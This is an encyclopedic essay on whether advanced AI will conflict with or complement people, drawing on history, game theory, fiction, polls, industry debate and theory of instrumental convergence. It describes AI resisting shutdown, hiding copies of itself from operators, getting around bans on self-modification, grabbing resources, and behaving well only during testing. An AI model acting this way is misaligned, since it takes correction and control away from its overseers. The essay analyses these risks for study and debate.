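# Whether advanced AI must be adversarial to human interests or can complement human activity

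## What "adversarial", "complementary" and "necessarily" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that otherwise require human thought. The term also refers to the machines themselves. People have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how the most capable of these machines would affect humanity. Some expect an AI strong enough to rival people to end up working against them. Others expect it to add to human thinking roughly as engines added to human muscle, and to leave people better off. The argument has become more pressing as AI systems increasingly work as agents, which pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions.

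Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. An AI is adversarial when its success comes at the expense of human interests, whatever the reason. "Complementary" has several meanings, and researchers measure them in different ways. The claim that AI will necessarily turn against us is far stronger than the claim that it probably will or that it might, though journalists tend to give all three the same headline.

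### Two early statements

The classic account of partnership is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He took the idea of symbiosis from biology, giving the example of an insect that pollinates the fig tree and whose larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, so that neither species can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together about as closely. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but the record suggested which parts of the job to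 hand over to a computer.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The interim might last 10 years or 500, and he thought those years would be the most creative in history. He did not present the division of labour as permanent either, saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

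In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

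Good saw both promise and danger in the machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. Like Licklider, he expected that until the machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in a close "symbiotic" relationship. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

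So Licklider and Good, the founders of the two opposed views, agreed that people and machines would first work as partners and that machines would later outthink people. Good, unlike Licklider, went on to ask what the machines would be aiming at by then, but neither argued that conflict was unavoidable.

### Hostility, indifference and competition

An AI could conflict with people out of hostility, because harming them is its goal, as with a weapon an army builds to kill enemy soldiers. It could also do so out of indifference, as when a system that runs a dam for maximum power floods a village because its goal doesn't include the villagers' safety. Or it could compete with people for resources, as when a system and a city need the same electricity, one for calculations and the other for heating.

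These call for different remedies. People can choose not to build the weapon, and the dam's operators can give the villagers' interests some weight in its goal. Competition is harder to eliminate because it can arise without hostility or indifference. A system that cares about people may still compete with them for scarce electricity to run its own project, just as friendly neighbours can quarrel over a well.

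In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model relations between people and AIs that roughly match human ability. Their argument rests mainly on competition. They observe that human goals and AI goals both take resources, so the two sides will have to compete for them. They add that the two sides will also conflict over the AI's own existence. Its owners have good reason to switch off a system with unwanted goals, and the system has good reason to resist because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. Neither conflict requires hatred. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power, which extends the worry to almost any goal.

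### Three payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes the situations more precisely. In the tables below, people choose a row and the AI chooses a column. The first number in each cell measures how well people do, and the second how well the AI does. The numbers are made up.

Suppose an AI has hidden a copy of itself on one of two servers, and its operators have time to search only one.

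| | AI hides the copy on server A | AI hides the copy on server B |
|---|---|---|
| People search server A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| People search server B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. This makes the situation zero-sum, and the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. Chess is also zero-sum, and *How To Become A Centaur*, an essay on people working with AI, describes the familiar story of man versus machine as a chess game in this sense.

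Now suppose that each side can either leave the other alone or try to disable it.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This situation is mixed-motive, meaning the sides' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer peace (3 each) to war (1 each). But people get 4 instead of 3 by attacking an AI that leaves them alone, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking an AI that attacks them. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same holds for the AI, so two rational players end up in a war that neither wants. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein argue that people and capable AIs with conflicting goals will probably find themselves in one under today's laws.

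Finally, suppose a person and an AI have an hour to check a report. Each can check one thing, and both care only that the report is right.

| | AI checks the figures | AI checks the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks the figures | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Person checks the wording | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

In a common-interest relationship, whatever is better for one party is better for the other. The two can still fail, but only by mixing up who does what. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, puts the relationship between a person and an aligned AI agent, meaning one with the goals and conduct its makers and users intend, in this class. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats full common interest as a particularly easy case and holds that most real interactions are mixed-motive.

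An AI and people may seldom face a zero-sum game. If two players have two choices each, and only the order of their preferences counts, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* reports that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. But this is a count of possible games, and it is little guide to how often each one comes up. The games with some common interest also include the prisoner's dilemma. Two sides can share an interest in peace and still go to war, so an AI can be adversarial even when the situation isn't zero-sum.

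### What decides which table applies

Some of the deciding facts concern the AI. Its goals may include all, some or none of what people want. A modest amount of resources may be enough to satisfy those goals, or more may always be better. Salib and Goldstein name three conditions for a dangerous conflict: conflicting goals, strategic reasoning (the ability to anticipate what others will decide and plan around it) and at least moderate power. A system without strategic reasoning would not anticipate its own shutdown, and people can control a weak one. An overwhelmingly strong system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, in which case there may be little strategic interaction left to analyse.

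Other facts concern the world, including how scarce the disputed thing is, whether either side can destroy the other, whether anyone enforces promises, and what legal status AI systems have. An AI system is currently its owner's property. To use Salib and Goldstein's figures, an owner whose system shares 40 percent of the owner's goals would prefer one that shares 80 percent, and a system able to reason strategically can infer that its owner has a reason to alter or replace it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that both sides would lose a long run of profitable trades if they fought.

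A small change to the second table shows why that could matter. If peaceful trade raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner, which still yields 4, becomes the worse choice. Attack remains the best response to an attack, so war is still a stable outcome and each side needs some reason to trust the other. But peace is now stable too, without any change in the AI's final goals.

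### Whose interests

The tables treat "people" as one player, as do Salib and Goldstein, who follow models of war that treat a whole state as one actor. This simplification is reasonable for some purposes and bad for others, because "human interests" can mean the interests of the people who use an AI, of the people whose work it affects, or of humanity as a whole.

Whether an AI is adversarial depends on whose interests are being considered. An AI that translates contracts cheaply is good for the client and bad for the translator, and has little effect on humanity as a whole. A system that helps a government spy on its critics may do exactly what its user intends while harming those critics. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two rival groups each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict with each other. An AI can therefore be in a common-interest game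 with its owner and in something close to a zero-sum game with a stranger.

### Augmentation, synergy and economic complements

The friendlier vocabulary needs the same care. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two results that casual talk of "humans and AI working together" runs into one. Augmentation means that a human with an AI does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than the human alone and also better than the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write this as a pair of subtractions. With P for performance, H for the human and A for the AI:

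- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that found augmentation without synergy. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. The advice made people 14 points more accurate, which is augmentation. But the pair was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so there was no synergy, and the AI alone was the best choice if only accuracy mattered. When the same experimenters had people classify pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73, and the two together 90, which is synergy because the pair did better than either alone.

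Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI performs better than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that people can achieve it by always taking the AI's advice, which raises the question of why, law and ethics aside, a human should be involved at all. In the hotel-review task, that policy would have scored 73 percent, better than people did by using their judgement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also find augmentation but no synergy on average across several hundred papers.

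Many researchers use "complementarity" for what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn against making it the gold standard, because it is only a relative measure. A person who is right 30 percent of the time and an AI that is right 35 percent of the time achieve it if they are right 40 percent of the time together. It also doesn't account for how much time and effort the collaboration takes, or whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

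To economists, by contrast, a complement is an input that raises the value of human labour, and a substitute is one that lowers it. That value can move in the opposite direction from human performance. The hotel AI made people better at the task but also gave an employer a reason to stop paying them for it. A single system can also substitute for one human ability while complementing another. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence that once strong chess programs helped choose moves, traditional playing skill predicted results less well, while skill in choosing, configuring and managing the programs began to matter.

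### Necessary, likely by default, possible

The claims that conflict between advanced AI and people is necessary, likely by default, or possible each require different evidence. Conflict is necessary if no advanced AI could avoid it under any arrangement. It is likely by default if it would usually happen unless somebody took steps to prevent it. It is possible if it could happen at all.

The claim that advanced AI is necessarily adversarial allows no exceptions, so one sound counterexample refutes it. The counterexample must be a highly capable AI, since the harmlessness of pocket calculators proves nothing about advanced systems. It need not exist yet. A coherent case of such an AI whose goals or circumstances give it no reason to fight would be enough. Refuting the weaker claim that advanced AI could be adversarial would require showing that no such system could be, which no number of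 peaceful examples can do.

The claim about defaults is the hard one, and most of the serious argument is about it. Salib and Goldstein write that large-scale conflict will be "the default", meaning the default under present law for AIs with the three features they list. The rest of their article is about how to change that default, so they think conflict is likely but not necessary. "Default" always needs a baseline, such as today's laws or today's training methods, and two people who assume different baselines can seem to disagree when they don't.

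A good record with today's systems would largely settle the question for those systems, but not for much stronger ones. A system that cannot win a fight with humans has a reason to behave well whether or not its goals match ours, so its good behaviour is consistent with either possibility. Salib and Goldstein consider present-day AI too weak for genuine strategic competition, and give the example of GPT-4, a language model that people could turn off instantly. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its successors can do much more, so that judgement may not hold for long. A good record would be stronger evidence if systems kept behaving well as their chances of getting away with bad behaviour increased.

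## Hostile and helpful AI in fiction and public opinion

Writers imagined how advanced AI would behave long before anyone could observe it, and many of the images in public debate still come from their stories. In the best-known stories, a machine turns on the people who made it, for reasons that vary considerably from one work to the next.

### Why the machines rebel

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and derives from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial people called robots as cheap workers, and governments later arm them as soldiers. The robots revolt against their exploitation because a scientist at the factory has altered some of them to feel more, and they have come to resent their masters. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

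In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by the director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the spacecraft's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after learning that two astronauts mean to disconnect it. The film hardly explains why HAL began to malfunction, but Clarke's novel attributes it to a conflict between HAL's design and its orders. HAL's designers built it to give accurate information, and its mission controllers then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts.

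In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that no human mistake can start a war. Colossus makes contact with a Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then takes control of the world, arguing that human rule leads to war, and promises to end famine and disease. Skynet, the enemy in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is another military computer that controls missiles. When its operators are frightened by its progress and try to shut it down, Skynet starts a nuclear war to survive.

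Only Čapek's robots act mainly out of hatred. HAL and Skynet fight to stay switched on, and Colossus pursues the peace it was built to keep, with little regard for anything else people value. Each conflict begins with a human decision, such as giving the machine contradictory orders or control of weapons. Even these pessimistic stories don't present conflict as following from intelligence alone.

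### Machines that help

The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex" and complained that such stories presented knowledge itself as the danger, when engineers normally put safeguards on dangerous tools. His own robots obey Three Laws, which he first set out in full in 1942. A robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

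In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy have quietly taken control of human affairs because they judge that people will be better off. As in *Colossus*, the machines end up in control, but here they do so without missiles. One character calls the takeover horrible, while another suggests it may be wonderful.

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks portrayed a similar arrangement as a good life. In his Culture novels (1987 to 2012), vastly intelligent "Minds" run the starships and habitats, and people live as they please without needing to work. The Minds could manage without humans but enjoy having them around. Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987 to 1994), is a helpful colleague who serves under a human captain and wants to become more human. His brother, Lore, has much the same design but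 is murderous. At a hearing in a 1989 episode, a judge must decide whether Data is property that Starfleet may take apart for study, and rules that Data may choose. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights raises a similar question.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorts its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

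| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control connects the two columns. An army of machines is welcome while its owners command it and terrifying once they lose control of it. Only the last fear requires machines that fight people. The other three could come true with machines that do exactly what their users ask. For example, people might prefer an agreeable artificial companion to their neighbours.

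Cave and Dihal were classifying ideas, so they didn't measure what share of fictional AIs are hostile. A later survey, *Scary Robots*, turned their eight categories into claims. It asked members of the British public to describe AI as they would to a friend, then gave them a definition and asked about each claim. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, drew more excitement than concern.

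### Why plots favour conflict

Novelists have little to write about when a machine works as intended. Even Asimov, who set out to write about safe robots, based most of his plots on the Three Laws going wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal calls the Laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Her colleague Beth Singler says that "dystopia can be fun" and that most of these stories are by and for young white men.

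Fiction may also portray AI as hostile for a deeper reason. In a lecture, Dihal argues that our hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, and that those qualities would also leave the machines free to refuse. A robot nurse with the judgement to care for a patient might also decide to leave. This possibility is a good source of drama, but it assumes that judgement and independence come together, which an engineer would want to test.

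Stories about AI are not evidence of how likely their events are. Crime novels set in quiet villages contain many murders, but nobody uses them to estimate how dangerous villages are. The author chooses the ending, and each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen in exactly that way. People also feared intelligent machines long before the machines were capable. In the 1940s, newspapers warned that humans might become "victims of their own brain products". The press found an early version of Alan Turing's ACE computer, which could do almost nothing by today's standards, "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" (Oxford University Press, 2018).

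Fiction provides only limited evidence about what kinds of AI are possible. The benevolent Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are weak evidence that advanced AI can avoid conflict with humans, because Banks didn't have to explain how anyone would build them or what would keep them kind for centuries. Skynet, in the Terminator films, is equally weak evidence that a catastrophe is possible. Stories may also influence AI systems directly, because developers train them on text that includes fiction, but it would take experiments to find out.

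### Indifference is not malice

Some sceptics mistakenly dismiss warnings about AI because they resemble fiction. In City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a columnist takes the philosopher Nick Bostrom to believe that intelligent machines will be hostile to us. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, includes a thought experiment about a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. The columnist calls this "very early science fiction", straight out of the poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797).

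The comparison is apt, but it supports Bostrom's argument. The enchanted broom in the poem isn't hostile to the apprentice. It fetches water as ordered and floods the house because the apprentice doesn't know how to stop it. The paperclip machine is dangerous in the same way, as is the dam that floods a village. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this point in 2008 when he wrote that an AI could have another use for your atoms without hating or loving you.

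This reply answers the objection that machines can't feel hatred, but it doesn't show that an indifferent and uncontrollable AI is likely. Showing that requires a separate argument about the goals and behavior of capable agents.

The cognitive scientist Tony Prescott offered a different reason for calm in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*. He argued that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people together with all the loyal AI they could command, and that people and AI together would beat either alone. The argument also applies to an indifferent AI. But it assumes that some powerful AI stays loyal and that people still add something to what a strong machine can do. To support the second assumption, Prescott cited the success of human-computer teams in chess.

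### What the public thinks

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In 2021, 37 percent had been more concerned than excited. The question didn't cover the reasons for concern, so the results don't distinguish people who fear losing a job from people who fear a hostile AI like Skynet.

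Five American polls on the pace of AI show that a question's wording greatly affects the answers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the polls with their exact questions.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
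| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
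| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were taken about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and a pause lasting only until someone had checked their safety, which is easier to agree to than an open-ended pause. The wording probably explains much of the gap, though the pollsters also used different samples. A majority favored caution in every poll. In the four polls that published figures by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, and a majority of Republicans favored caution in all but the CBS poll.

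Few surveys ask about advanced AI that works well. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 65 percent opposed a world without work, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Seventy-two percent opposed legal rights for AI, which Salib and Goldstein propose. Teslo, who criticizes such futures herself, concludes that the public is rejecting "AI gone right".

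People are more relaxed about AI as an assistant. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), based on the same June survey, reports that Americans are generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely want a human to review its work. AI translation for patients was the most widely accepted use, and AI decisions on insurance claims were the least. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with uses such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable.

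### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, the median country had 34 percent of adults more concerned than excited about AI, 16 percent more excited than concerned, and 42 percent equally concerned and excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were mainly concerned, a share that only Italy matched, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans, the lowest share.

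Wealth explains some of the differences between countries. A 2026 poll covered in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* found the United States and Canada the most pessimistic about whether AI would improve society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich but relaxed about AI, and YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* shows a divide even among wealthy Western countries.

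Two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, show how much survey results about AI depend on the question asked. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern. Both can be right, since people can expect AI to destroy jobs and still expect good things from it overall. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) adds that familiarity with AI varies so much that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another.

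Public opinion is much better evidence about what human interests are than about what an advanced AI would do, because most respondents have no special knowledge of advanced AI. If most people want to make the major decisions themselves, an AI that takes those decisions away harms one of their interests even when it decides well.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, though their skill at building AI systems may not extend to forecasting the effects. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent or more.

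Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, and that three versions gave a median of 5 percent and the fourth gave 10 percent. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one odd phrase produced the number, but it answers Dietterich less well, since all four versions raised extinction and researchers who shared his objection may also have declined.

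Open questions get different answers. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about a University College London survey, researchers who could name their own worries mostly chose misinformation, job loss and surveillance. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well name misinformation first.

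Some people closer to safety work are more pessimistic. Teslo notes that the head of alignment at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has put the probability of extinction above 10 percent. All these figures are judgements that can't be based on a record of past cases. They also cover more than adversarial AI, since people could cause a catastrophe by misusing an obedient system. Going by these figures, the typical respondent thinks disaster is possible but unlikely.

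### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should let a well-behaved superintelligence make decisions for them. In that future, AI would be neither a hostile machine nor a partner.

In an October lecture, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) gives the example of an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but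 that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

The quarrel began on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument draws on self-driving cars. Once the cars are demonstrably safer, it holds, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths, and the same reasoning could apply to curing diseases or preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep their agency over the future.

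Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

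Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks.

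Amodei's distinction fits some of those remarks better than others. Letting a machine make a life-critical decision can be a task in his sense, but letting machines decide who receives what in an economy, which he offered as one possibility among several, looks much more like government. Mills's account of opinion inside Anthropic relies on unnamed sources, so it can't establish how common the view is there. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

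On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. He argues that the other proposals are worse or would collapse, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all.

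The executives disagree less than the headlines suggested, since all of them say publicly that they want people to remain in charge. They haven't settled how many tasks a society can delegate to AI before human control becomes a formality. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then still hold all their formal powers but have little idea how to use them.

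### Critics of the word "superhuman"

Some critics think this debate misdescribes AI. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling AI "superhuman" because it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. She argues that a machine may calculate with superhuman speed or accuracy without being more than human. In 2023 Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, raised this objection with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had warned of losing control to superhuman AIs. She worries that people who hear "superhuman" often enough will come to value human judgement less and give it up more readily.

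Vallor is right that "superhuman" easily shifts from describing performance on a task to describing a whole being. Applied to a task, it means only that a machine does that task better than the best humans. Her distinction doesn't make the machines safe, because a system can flood a village without being conscious. Vallor doesn't claim otherwise, and she agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unpredictable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous.

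In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as human collectives. In his view, a company or a scientific community is already smarter than any of its members, and AI should be part of such groups. He also rejects the idea of AI as a separate being that will save or destroy us, and argues that separating AI from people makes systems both dangerous and unproductive.

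In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that company leaders make themselves indispensable and attract huge investment by warning of a catastrophe that they say only they can prevent. Meanwhile, he argues, governments give less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He adds that forecasters have been promising since the middle of the twentieth century that human-level AI is a couple of decades away.

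Altman and others have a conflict of interest because they warn about technology they are racing to build. That is a reason to check their predictions against evidence from people with less to gain, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false. The history of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence against such predictions than it was when O'Sullivan wrote. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have since convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. The insiders may be wrong too, but they now have far more than thought experiments to support their view.

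## The theoretical case that capable AI will conflict with people

The theorists who worry most about AI think that almost any motive would be enough to turn a capable AI against people, because of instrumental convergence. The modern form of the argument is nearly twenty years old, and philosophers and mathematicians have since worked out fairly precisely which parts of it are sound.

### The chess robot

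In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture to AI researchers, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that even a chess-playing robot could hurt people. If the robot values only chess, it has a strong reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone gave it a different one. Extra computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro thinks the result would resemble "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

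The robot's designers need not have programmed any of this. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows for designers to counteract the drives, and Omohundro hoped they would, but he expected it to be difficult. For example, if they forbid a system to modify itself, a clever system may get around the ban by building a second program to make the changes.

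Omohundro also gave an argument for why advanced systems would pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, paying for fuel and gaining nothing. He expected self-improving systems to find and remove such inconsistencies until they behaved like the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks.

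### Any goal, much the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a very intelligent system could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. A common objection is that a truly wise being would see that such a goal is pointless. Bostrom replies that a machine could plan very well without grasping moral truths, even if there are some that would move any fully rational being.

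The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It becomes worrying only when combined with Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence. He lists five means that would serve a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

Even a system with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Suppose a system's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the system and it has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

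That "if" matters, and Bostrom is more careful about such conditions than many who cite him. He notes that an agent with access to good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent facing rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile. His most dramatic predictions, such as the colonisation of the universe, are about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

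Bostrom also gives an extreme example of a machine behaving well only while this serves its goal. If the goal were to calculate the digits of pi, the machine might help people until it expected that destroying them would let it calculate more digits.

### Carlsmith's six premises

It takes several more steps to get from these theses to a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set them out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

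1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

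"Powerful" here means better than the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the further precondition that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a system could hardly behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

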